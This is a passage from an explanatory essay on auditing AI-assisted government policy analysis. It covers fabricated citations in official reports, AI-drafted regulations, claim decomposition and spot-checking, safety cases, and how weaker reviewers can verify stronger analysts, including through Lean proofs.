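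Deloitte said it had "selectively used" AI for a small number of citations and stood by its recommendations, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. In August 2026, Brake reported that the watchdog could not investigate the firm (*Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*). Internal emails showed that Deloitte had helped write the government's response to Brake's original story.

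On April 10, 2026, South Africa's communications department published a draft national policy on AI for public comment. The news site News24 then found that at least six of the draft's 67 academic references did not exist. Editors of several of the journals confirmed this, according to ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy*. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft before the end of the month. In TimesLIVE's *Minister Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy* (2026), he says the most plausible explanation is that staff included AI-generated citations without checking them.

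The most serious consequence so far came in August 2026, when a U.S. judge blocked the Department of Health and Human Services from applying new conditions to grants for preventing teen pregnancy. *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) blocks the conditions until a final ruling. According to HealthDay (2026), the judge ruled that the department had backed the conditions with studies that appear not to exist. He called such citations a hallmark of AI, but nobody has established what the department used. The citations were only part of the reason for his decision. The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies* quotes him as saying that the department had given no explanation or evidence for requiring every program to teach only abstinence. *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026) reports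 that the department's earlier cancellation of grants remained in effect.

These cases are poor evidence of how often governments use language models or how often the models fail, because outsiders noticed them through their fake references. If an official had used a model and then checked its sources, journalists would have had no fake references to find.

### Drafting rules with language models

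In the United States, some officials want language models to write regulations. In July 2025, the Washington Post reported on a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led. The presentation proposed using an AI tool to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. The tool would compare each rule with the statute behind it, flag the parts the law did not require, and draft the repeal documents for lawyers to edit. The housing department had reportedly used it on more than a thousand sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee there told the Post that the tool had made errors, including misreading the law.

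The employee's complaint is important because this kind of error can't be caught by checking for fake references. The statute and the regulation both exist, so somebody has to read both and understand how they fit together to find the error.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the U.S. Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to draft rules with a version of Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He typed in a topic suggested by an audience member, and Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

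Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that drafting a rule with Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted complete drafts ready for White House review within 30 days. According to meeting notes, he also said the department did not need perfect or even very good rules and wanted "good enough." Neither he nor the department's press office responded to ProPublica's requests for comment.

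In public, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has taken a different tone. Its rule on its own procedures, which took effect in May 2026, says the department does its best work with robust public input, the best available data, and sound law and economics. These positions could be consistent if staff used the time they saved to check the drafts. But the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so it is hard to see who would check them.

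The 80% to 90% figure is also a misleading measure of how much work remains. Most of the words in a proposed rule are in the preamble, where the agency explains why it chose one option over another. One employee remembered the presenter calling this text "word salad". A model can write a fluent paragraph comparing two braking standards even if nobody at the department has compared them. Readers then cannot trace the comparison to a person who made the judgment, which is a more serious problem than a missing footnote. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026), a lawyer argues that merely proofreading such a draft would not satisfy an agency's legal duty to consider the issues itself, though he acknowledges that no court has tested the argument.

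Zerzan also talked about "flooding the zone". Issuing more rules would weaken outside checking even if each rule were as good as before. Suppose outside groups can examine 20 rules a year thoroughly. They can cover half the rules if the department issues 40 but only a tenth if it issues 200, so a weak analysis is much more likely to get past them.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Invented references are among the easiest errors to catch. If looking up a reference takes five minutes, one person can check 500 of them in about 42 hours. Even a partial check often works. Six of South Africa's 67 academic references were fake, so a random sample of 20 would have included at least one of them about 89% of the time. The American children's health report had a much smaller share of fakes, but a random sample of 50 references would still have included at least one of its seven about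 52% of the time. A program that looks up titles in a library database could check all the references in minutes.

Reporters found other problems in the same health report that took more work to identify:

| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The study of adolescent anxiety | Look in the journal |
| The source gives different facts | An 800% rise in antipsychotic prescriptions from 1993 to 2009, when the paper found an eightfold increase from 1995 to 2005 | Read the paper |
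| The source is about something else | A review of antidepressants, cited to show that therapy works as well as drugs or better | Read the methods, or ask an author |
| The source is too narrow | A figure for asthma overprescription, presented as true of all American children | Know the field, and look for other data |

The last row concerns the nonexistent asthma study attributed to Harold Farber. Farber had done similar research in one Texas insurance program, using data from 2011 to 2015. He said the commission's conclusion would have been an overgeneralization even if it had cited his real work correctly. Replacing the fake reference with the real one would therefore have made the claim look better supported without making it much more reliable.

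Deloitte's Australian report contained a similar error. It cited an article by Terry Carney, a welfare law scholar, to support a recommendation about modular software design, and got the title wrong. Rudge complained that the real article argues against imposing excessive conditions on people who receive benefits, a problem that correcting the title would not have fixed.

A wrong assumption with a real citation is worse still. Suppose an analyst accurately quotes a 5% fall in sales from a careful study of a similar tax on the same product in one state. Many people in that state could avoid the tax by shopping across the border, which they cannot do with a national tax. If sales fall by only 2% under the national tax, the bill will raise $176 million instead of the estimated $140 million. Checking the citation would not reveal the error. An auditor would have to know about the cross-border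 shopping, and would then need other evidence to estimate the right figure.

Deloitte and the former education minister both defended their documents by saying that the false references had not affected the recommendations. That can be true. A finding based on an inspection of computer code does not depend on a law article in a footnote, and few would dispute that the pandemic was hard on respiratory therapists. The defense is less convincing for nurses' retention payments, because the claim that they save money needs evidence. Deloitte could have supported its defense by listing each affected claim, the recommendations that relied on it and the remaining evidence.

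Fake references have been useful to auditors because they suggest that nobody read the document carefully. They will probably become rarer, because models that search the web can cite pages that exist, and officials who have seen these scandals will run a reference checker before they publish. Readers will not be able to tell from the cleaner documents whether anyone has examined the assumptions.

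The simple check of searching for a cited study may also become less reliable. According to an analysis in the journal Nature, cited by ABP Live, over 2.5% of academic papers published in 2025 contained at least one citation that a model may have invented, up from 0.3% in 2024. As those papers spread, a search for a nonexistent study will more often turn up other papers that cite it, and a hurried checker might take them as proof that the study exists.

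### Using language models to check

Language models can also help people examine evidence, and some of these uses are easy to audit. The British government built a tool called Consult to sort the written responses to public consultations, which can number in the tens of thousands. The model proposes a list of themes, officials edit the list, and the model then assigns each response to one or more themes. An official who doubts that a theme is real can read the responses assigned to it.

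The developers first tested Consult on a live consultation in 2025, using about 2,000 responses to a Scottish proposal to regulate cosmetic procedures. They reported an F1 score of about 0.76. F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the tool's labels that officials accepted and *R* is the share of the officials' final labels that the tool had found. For example, the score would be 0.76 if the tool's list and the officials' final list each had 100 labels and shared 76. Officials corrected the tool's labels instead of starting from scratch, so they may have let some doubtful ones stand.

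Later in 2025, the government reported that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, or about 1.6 seconds per response, so they could have read only a small sample.

Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how common each theme is, but a bad way to find the one response that matters most, such as the one with the trade association's invoices in the filter example. A tool that filed that response under "concerns about cost", with 3,000 general complaints, would score well on the sample, and officials might never see the invoices. Officials could reduce this risk by having the model separately flag every response that contains data or challenges a specific number.

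Language models have improved quickly at rerunning other people's analysis. CORE-Bench, a test that researchers at Princeton introduced in 2024, gives an AI system the code and data from a published paper and asks it to reproduce particular results. It covers 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. On the hardest version, the system has to install the right software and work out how to run the code. The best system in the original test used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and succeeded on 21% of these tasks. By December 2025, a system using Claude Opus 4.5, released the month before, scored about 95% after the researchers corrected grading mistakes, and they declared the benchmark solved.

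Language models can now help auditors rerun somebody else's old code, which is a large change because the work is tedious and people often fail at it. If CBO's published models came with their data, a newspaper could have a language model rerun all of them. But a successful rerun also reproduces any errors in the original analysis, as it would have done with Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet error.

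The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published social science, tested whether AI helps people find such errors. In 2024 it randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some could only give ChatGPT minimal guidance while it did the work. Brodeur and colleagues (2025) found that the first two groups were about equally good at reproducing results. Teams in the third group succeeded 57 percentage points less often than teams without AI.

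More surprisingly, teams without AI found on average 0.7 more major errors than teams with an AI assistant, and 1.1 more than teams led by AI. Perhaps people who had an assistant read the code less closely. The models are now more than two years old, and the CORE-Bench results suggest that the gap in reproduction would be much smaller today. But better models may not make people read more closely, since an assistant that is usually right gives them even less reason to check.

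Calculating taxes is a hard test for language models because a mistake early in a return carries through to the end. In 2025, the software company Column Tax released TaxCalcBench, a set of 51 fairly simple federal returns with known answers. The best models available that summer, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got fewer than a third of the returns completely right. They made arithmetic mistakes, misjudged who qualified for credits, and applied tax rates directly when the law requires a lookup table.

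The last of these mistakes is usually harmless. The table goes up in steps of $50, so taxable incomes of $50,001 and $50,049 are taxed the same amount, and a model that applies the 22% rate to exactly $50,049 will overstate the tax by about $5. Misjudging a credit, however, can make a family's calculated tax wrong by thousands of dollars. These scores are weak evidence about the models of October 2026, which are several generations newer.

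A better way to use a language model for this work is to have it translate a question into inputs for a tax calculator, such as PolicyEngine's, which then does the calculation. A reader can see the inputs, rerun them and compare the answer with another program's. If the model does the calculation itself, the reader gets a number and an explanation that may not describe how the model produced the number.

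### What official analysts disclose

CBO uses AI tools for code and documentation, which is one of the safer uses because other analysts can read and test the code. AI use would matter more if a model had suggested the assumptions, for instance by choosing which studies to average when estimating how taxpayers respond to a tax. CBO could disclose such use in a sentence in the "Basis of Estimate."

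The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. It has also built its own AI tool, Project Galileo, to help staff search and summarize its past work. GAO has a long-standing practice, called referencing, that would have caught most of the errors described in this section. Before GAO publishes a report, an experienced auditor who did not work on it checks the facts and figures against the evidence in the files and considers whether the conclusions follow.

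Most disclosure rules apply to tools or agencies rather than particular documents. White House guidance from April 2025 requires U.S. executive agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year. A citizen could learn from the list that DOT drafts rules with Gemini, but not which rules or paragraphs. The guidance does not cover CBO or GAO, because they work for Congress. British departments must publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, and Australian agencies must publish general statements about how they use AI.

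Rules for contractors can be more specific. According to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*, Canadian authorities changed their tender documents after the Deloitte case, and bidders must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning". This requirement would have helped in Canada, but only partly in Australia, where Deloitte disclosed the use it intended and then used AI for something else. Contracts should also require contractors to state how they used AI once the work is finished.

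Ascher suggests that people commenting on a proposed rule should ask the US Department of Transportation whether it used AI. They could cite the department's own procedures, which support publishing the material information it relies on. The department could answer that a drafting tool is no more "material information" than a word processor. That answer seems right if the model only tidied sentences, but not if it chose the evidence.

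A record of who checked what would be more helpful than even a complete list of AI uses. "We used AI in preparing this report" could describe an analyst who used it to correct some grammar or one who never opened the studies. For each important claim, a department could record the page of the source that supports it and the name of the person who read that page. Checking 500 references at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours. At C$100 an hour, that would cost C$12,500, less than 1% of what Newfoundland and Labrador paid for its health staffing plan.

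## Breaking an analysis into claims that can be checked separately

A department that wants to record who checked each important claim must first decide what counts as one claim. "The bill will cost $25 billion" is one sentence, but it depends on the wording of the law, the number of families who qualify, how many of them apply, and many calculations. Decomposition means splitting an analysis into smaller claims that people or programs can check one at a time. A lawyer can then check the statute while an economist checks the assumptions about behavior, so nobody has to understand the whole analysis.

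A good decomposition lets someone check each part without checking the others first. The parts must be enough to establish the conclusion if they are all true, and they must leave out nothing that would change it. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) adds that a claim should make sense out of context and be too small to divide further without losing meaning. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its program sometimes left a compound statement whole and then accepted it on partial evidence. For example, a checker might pass "the credit is refundable and nearly every eligible family claims it" after confirming only that the credit is refundable.

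### A refundable tax credit in eight claims

The U.S. child tax credit reduces the income tax that parents owe. The credit is refundable if the government pays parents whatever remains after their tax reaches zero. According to the Tax Foundation's *Make the Child Tax Credit Fully Refundable*, the law limits the refund to 15% of income above $2,500, up to $1,700 per child. A parent with one child who earns $10,000 and owes no income tax therefore gets 15% of $7,500, or $1,125. Full refundability would remove both limits, so the parent would get the whole credit, $2,200 in 2026.

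Goldin, Maag and Michelmore (2021), in *Estimating the Net Fiscal Cost of a Child Tax Credit Expansion*, estimated the cost of giving the full $2,000 credit in force in 2020 to every family below the upper income limits. They took family incomes from a Census survey, calculated each family's tax with TAXSIM, and then applied the full credit. The direct cost was $25.49 billion a year. They expected parents to work slightly less, which would cost another $0.74 billion, and children in poorer families to earn more as adults, which would bring in $4.99 billion in extra tax.

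The table splits this estimate into eight claims. The times are rough guesses.

| Claim | Content | Who could check it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory text | The law limits refunds, and the bill removes the limits | A layperson with the statute and the bill | An hour |
| Baseline | Without the bill, the $2,000 credit continues unchanged | A layperson | An hour |
| Eligible population | About 30% of tax-filing families with children gain, by an average of $2,255 | An expert with a tax program and the public survey | A few days |
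| Take-up | Every eligible family claims the credit | An expert with tax records | Months |
| Data imputation | The survey gives the right incomes, and the analysts grouped people into the right tax returns | An expert with linked survey and tax records | Months, plus legal access |
| Behavioral response | Parents earn slightly less | An expert | Days to check the cited studies, years to produce better ones |
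| Arithmetic | 25.49 + 0.74 − 4.99 = 21.24 | Anyone for this sum, a program for the totals behind it | Minutes |
| Value choice | Children's later earnings count, discounted at 2% a year | Nobody can verify it, but citizens can debate it | A few days for a panel |

The quick checks are still worth doing. Goldin and colleagues print one of their high-end responses to extra income as 0.40, although every comparable figure is negative. A careful reader can spot what is probably a missing minus sign, but would need the code to find out whether it affected the results.

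Estimates for the same policy can differ greatly because they start from different baselines, so a reader should be able to check which law each estimate assumes would otherwise apply. In 2021, the child tax credit was due to fall from $2,000 to $1,000 after 2025. *Memo*, a note by Landry and Nuñez for the Jain Family Institute, a research organization, cites JCT estimates that making the $2,000 credit fully refundable would cost $12 billion a year while that credit was already law, and about $86 billion a year after it expired. The difference of about $74 billion a year is the cost of keeping the larger credit.

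Take-up is much harder to check. Landry and Nuñez estimated $17 billion a year, while JCT estimated $12 billion. Landry and Nuñez assumed that every eligible family would claim the credit, and did not know whether JCT had done the same. A take-up rate of about 71% would explain the whole gap. But they also suspected that the survey counted too many parents as having no income, and nobody could separate the two explanations without tax records.

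The behavioral response has attracted the most argument. Burman, Strauss and colleagues, in *CTC Reform Could Help Millions Of Low-Income Children*, say that predictions that many parents would leave work are overstated, though they expect the more generous 2021 credit to reduce employment somewhat. Goldin and colleagues estimate that 386,000 to 675,000 parents would leave work under that version, while other economists had predicted about 1.5 million. An expert can quickly check whether an analyst quoted the underlying studies correctly, but this would not settle which studies apply to a new policy.

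Burman and colleagues also mention an argument that parents deserve help if they stop working for a while to look after a small child. People who accept that argument could accept every number in the estimate but not count the lost work as a cost. The choice of discount rate also depends partly on values. Goldin and colleagues assume that children's higher earnings appear after an average of 11 years, so discounting at 3% instead of 2% would reduce the $4.99 billion by about a tenth.

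### How much a spot check can find

A full analysis may contain hundreds of claims, and few auditors have time to check them all. Suppose there are 200 claims, 4 of them are wrong, and an auditor checks 40 at random. It is easiest to start with the chance of missing all four errors. The auditor leaves 160 claims unchecked, so the chance that a particular wrong claim is among them is 160/200. If it is, 159 of the other 199 claims are also unchecked, so the chance of missing a second error is 159/199, and so on:

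(160/200) × (159/199) × (158/198) × (157/197) ≈ 0.41

The chance of finding at least one error is therefore about 59%. In general, if *K* of *N* claims are wrong and the auditor checks *n* of the *N*, this chance is 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

The auditor would have to check 105 of the 200 claims for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four errors. If only one claim is wrong, checking 40 gives a 20% chance of finding it. If 13 claims were wrong, a sample of 40 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Finding no errors in a sample of that size is therefore good evidence that fewer than 13 claims are wrong, but poor evidence that fewer than four are.

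These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every error in the sample. If the auditor recognizes only 60% of them, the chance of finding at least one of the four errors falls from 59% to 40%.

That may be realistic for difficult material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in their own fields, where a single claim can take hours to verify. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the rest, and the specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly. Four-fifths of the hidden claims contained planted errors, so somebody who rejected everything would have scored 80%. These figures imply that the specialists caught between about half and three-quarters of the planted errors.

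### Which claims to check first

Checking claims at random gives a wrong footnote the same weight as a wrong take-up rate. If only 80% of eligible families claimed the credit, Goldin and colleagues' estimate of its direct cost would fall by $5.1 billion a year. Switching from the lowest to the highest work response they took from the literature changes the cost by only $0.19 billion. An auditor with one week should therefore probably spend it on take-up, even though the public argument is mostly about work.

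More generally, suppose claim *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of being wrong, would change the result by *s*ᵢ if it were, and costs *c*ᵢ to check. An auditor with a limited budget should start with the claims for which *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / *c*ᵢ is largest. Financial auditors do something similar when they sample dollars instead of invoices, which makes a $1 million invoice a thousand times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 one. Huang and colleagues also favored important and risky claims when they chose 40 from each report for their specialists.

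Auditors should still check some of the minor claims at random. The values of *s*ᵢ usually come from the analyst's own model, which may understate a claim's importance. An analyst who knew that nobody would check the minor claims could also hide a convenient error in one of them or spread it over many. Auditors should draw the sample after the analysis is final.

### Factored cognition

Breaking an argument into separate claims would be most useful if people could judge the argument without any of them seeing all of it. In 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller, a founder of the research nonprofit Ought, proposed that people can divide tasks into small, mostly independent parts. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) calls this the factored cognition hypothesis.

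Ought (2020) tested a version of this with film reviews. An expert read a review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If the judges rejected any step, the whole claim failed.

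The verdicts were right for 69% of the 49 claims, but only with cutoffs the researchers chose after seeing the results. With those cutoffs, the judges accepted 11 claims, 10 of them correctly, and rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. A more ordinary cutoff reduced accuracy to 59%, while calling every claim false would have been right for 51%. This is weak support for the hypothesis, although the experiment was small and the judges disagreed widely about individual steps.

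Under the ordinary cutoff, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they failed to notice that evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations from a review of the film called the characters "kids" and "brats", which made the claim seem plausible. The full review made clear that the characters were older, but through scattered remarks that were hard to fit into a short quotation.

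Ought's rule that one bad step invalidates the argument is also too strict for a long analysis. If checkers wrongly reject 1% of sound claims, an analysis with 200 sound claims will pass only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). A rejected claim should therefore usually be checked again before anyone discards the estimate.

### Scoring text claim by claim

Language models have made it easier to split a document into claims and check each one. *FActScore* (2023) introduced the best-known method. One model breaks a text into short statements, each containing one piece of information, and another compares them with a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that the source supports.

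An analysis with 4 wrong claims out of 200 would score 98%, whether the errors were in footnotes or in its largest assumptions. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), the method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a statement, that every statement matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. All three assumptions are reasonable for a short biography but fail for the tax credit.

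Later methods fix some of this. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, weights claims by risk. The paper also examines 120 passages that a program had split into claims and finds problems in 11, mostly small changes in meaning or incomplete splitting. Splitting ordinary prose is therefore fairly reliable, at least in that field.

Judging the claims is less reliable, and how reliable it is depends heavily on the question. For *DEER* (2025), two people checked whether cited documents supported 100 claims, and their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For *NewsBench* (2026), experts checked factual claims in AI-written news, and their agreement was only 0.39 on a similar scale. That study's AI judge was more reliable when it accepted a claim than when it rejected one, so an auditor who uses such a program should treat its rejections as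 leads to follow up.

### When splitting helps

Early results on whether splitting claims makes checking more accurate were mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain in accuracy, and splitting raised the cost two to four times. One explanation, from Hu, Long and Wang's *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024), is that splitting makes each judgment easier, but every extra part is another chance to distort the original meaning or find the wrong evidence.

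In their comparison, splitting a claim into smaller parts helps only when *A*₁(1 − *E*) is larger than *A*₀(1 − *e*). Here *A*₀ is a checker's accuracy on the whole claim, *A*₁ is its accuracy on the smaller parts, *e* is the error from searching for evidence once, and *E* is the combined error from splitting and many searches. If *e* is 5% and *E* is 15%, a weak checker that improves from 60% to 80% on the smaller parts does better overall (68% against 57%), but a strong one that improves from 90% to 95% does worse (81% against 86%).

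Their experiments mostly fit this pattern. When they split Wikipedia claims into about four parts each, a weak checker's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) rose from 55% to 57%, but a stronger one's fell from 80% to 71%. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise found that the best claim size depends on the checker. Current models are much stronger than the ones in these tests, so splitting short claims may now do even less for accuracy. An auditor may still want to split them to see where an error is.

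More recent work suggests that evidence matters more than splitting a claim into parts. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on complicated rumors from Twitter. Without splitting, the model's F1 score was 0.56. With splitting, it rose to 0.63 when each part came with its own evidence and the researchers told the model whether that part was true. Without those answers, the score was 0.55. On a larger collection of claims, where every part came with the same documents and no answers, splitting reduced the score from 0.76 to 0.69.

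They tested only one fairly small model, and an auditor rarely has the right answers in advance. But the results suggest that an agency that publishes a list of claims should attach the page or table that supports each one, because a long list followed by a general bibliography may be harder to check than the original report.

Huang and colleagues found a promising way to use experts. An AI system checked the claims, and whenever it disagreed with the recorded verdict, it had to submit its reasons and evidence to a specialist, who decided which case was better. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%. Some of the gain probably came from the systems' searches and from looking at the same claims repeatedly, so it does not show how much it helped to have experts judge objections. Debate between AI systems over a tree of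 claims uses a similar idea.

### True claims that add up to a false conclusion

Checking each claim in an analysis does not reveal claims it should have included but didn't. Goldin and colleagues' description of the direct cost never mentions take-up, the share of eligible families who receive the benefit. Their calculation assumes that every eligible family receives it, so a program that extracted claims from the text would find no claim about take-up to check. They also review evidence that such benefits improve children's health but count only the effect on earnings, so the net cost could be lower than they estimate.

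*FactReasoner* (2025) uses a measure that penalizes texts with too few supported claims. In its example, a source supports 6 of a text's 14 claims, or 43%. If a good answer should contain 7 supported claims, the text has 86% of that number, and the combined score is 57%. But the measure counts all supported claims equally, so an analyst who left out take-up could make up for it by adding a correct sentence about the history of the credit.

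A better method is to have two people independently list the necessary claims before they read the analysis. If one lists 20, the other lists 25, and 15 appear on both lists, they have found 30 claims in all. The usual estimate of the total is 20 × 25 / 15, or about 33, so they have probably missed about three. The estimate is too low if both people tend to overlook the same claims, which is likely when they trained in the same field.

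Claims can also interact. Suppose a parent with no earnings gets nothing from a $2,000 nonrefundable credit. Making the credit refundable would give the parent $2,000, and raising it to $3,000 without making it refundable would give nothing. Doing both would give $3,000, although the two separate estimates add up to $2,000. Small errors can also compound. If an analyst multiplies the number of families, the take-up rate and the average gain, and each is 10% too high, an auditor who accepts errors of up to 10% would pass all three even though the total is 33% too high.

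Tests show that claim-by-claim scoring can fail badly when true claims are combined in a misleading way. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that scored 100% even though it was misleading, because it did not make clear which Dick Hanley each fact was about. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, rearranged the events in summaries of books and television episodes to imply a false story. When accurate summaries were paired with rearranged ones, FActScore identified the accurate one 50% of the time, the same as guessing. The best method they tested, which had a model read the whole text, managed 64%. Newer models would probably improve that result, but they would not help a method that ignores the order of events.

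The structure of a model is the hardest thing to list as a separate claim. In Goldin and colleagues' estimate, the work response adds about 3% to the direct cost. The Tax Foundation estimates that full refundability would cost $272.4 billion from 2027 through 2036 before counting effects on the economy and $334.9 billion, or 23% more, after counting them. The two estimates cover different years and different credits, so the comparison is rough. But the published responses in Goldin and colleagues' range, from $0.61 billion to $0.80 billion a year, all fall far below 23%.

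An auditor could confirm every response in the paper without learning whether it was reasonable to hold wages constant and leave out the wider economy. Even when every claim on the list is correct, the auditor still has to replicate the analysis to test whether the model is suitable.

### Safety cases

Engineers have long had to make complicated arguments that outsiders can review. One such argument is the safety case, which uses structured reasoning and evidence to show that a system, such as a railway signal or an oil platform, is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

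Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The main claim is at the top, with subclaims below it and evidence at the bottom. The diagram has boxes for assumptions and for the strategy that connects the subclaims to the main claim. For the tax credit, an assumption box would contain "every eligible family claims", and a strategy box "add up the gain for each family, holding wages constant". A reviewer could challenge both directly, whereas an automatic claim extractor might find neither in the original text.

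A diagram can look complete and still be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had not adequately addressed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

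Analysts who know which answer their minister wants could easily fill in the boxes in the same way. They also have fewer ways to discover their errors than engineers do, because an engineer can test a valve until it breaks, but an analyst never sees what would have happened under a different policy. A policy version of the safety case would therefore need at least one reviewer assigned to look for missing boxes and try to show that the estimate is wrong.

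## Whether a weaker judge can verify a stronger analyst

A reviewer who has to challenge an estimate may know far less than its author, especially if the author is an AI system. The review can still be useful, because people can often check answers they couldn't have found themselves. Suppose a ministry wants tax rates that raise $10 billion, leave the poorest fifth of households no worse off and cost no family more than $500. An AI system might have to search millions of combinations to find such rates, but an official with an open tax model could check its answer in one run, though the check would be only as good as the model.

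Computer scientists put a problem in the class P if a computer can solve it reasonably quickly, and in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. But some claims have no solution that can be checked quickly. For example, if an AI system proposes a combination of policies and claims that no other combination would cost families less, a single run of a policy model cannot confirm that claim.

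A judge can sometimes check such a claim by asking questions, a method computer scientists call an interactive proof. In a common example, a color-blind judge holds two balls, and a witness says that one is red and the other green. The judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A witness who can see the difference always answers correctly, but one who is bluffing has to guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million (1/2²⁰), so 20 correct answers can convince the judge that the colors differ even though he cannot see the difference himself.

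Around 1990, computer scientists proved that a judge with modest computing power can verify answers to a very large class of problems by questioning one witness, however powerful or dishonest. But the questions must concern something exact, such as a formula or a program. Nobody has a comparable way to verify an economist's estimate of how many people will stop buying a taxed product by questioning the economist.

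### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the easiest case for a weak verifier. An author can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step against fixed rules. The checking program is far simpler than the AI systems that now write proofs, and it applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results on long-standing problems. Each came with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, and the papers ran to 249 pages. A reader who trusts Lean can skip most of those pages, but still has to check that each formal theorem matches the paper's claim.

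It is easy to state a claim incorrectly in Lean. If an author declares 3 and 5 as natural numbers, which cannot be negative, Lean evaluates 3 minus 5 as 0. So if someone declares a government's revenue and spending as natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof that revenue minus spending never falls below zero, however large the deficit.

OpenAI's next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On October 6, it posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, most of them the work of an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

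Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, had a Lean proof of a main result. When Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the release on October 10 in *On mass-produced math* (2026), nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in these proofs matched the original problems.

The rest need human readers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven notable and only one verified in Lean.

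Accounts differ on who caught the sign error. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. If an outsider caught the error, that would be better evidence that the public can audit such work.

A correct proof may also be incomprehensible. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. He could still use Lean to check whether the theorem was true, but that would not give him the understanding he needed to explain the result to anyone else.

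Policy analysts could use this kind of checking for the parts of an estimate that consist of rules. PolicyEngine compares its tax calculator with TAXSIM on thousands of households, but a formal proof could show that two programs agree for every possible household. It could also show that $140 million follows from a 5% fall in sales, but not that sales will fall by 5%.

Theorems and estimates also differ in how selective reporting affects them. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so it produced publishable results for about 9% of them. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too. They would help readers judge the unverified papers, but a properly verified theorem is true however many other attempts failed. In statistics, the number of failed attempts affects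 how much a result can be trusted. If an AI system tested 4,000 policies that had no effect, using the usual 5% threshold, it would find about 200 "significant" effects by chance. An auditor could rerun those 200 analyses, get the same numbers, and wrongly conclude that the effects were real.

### How debate works

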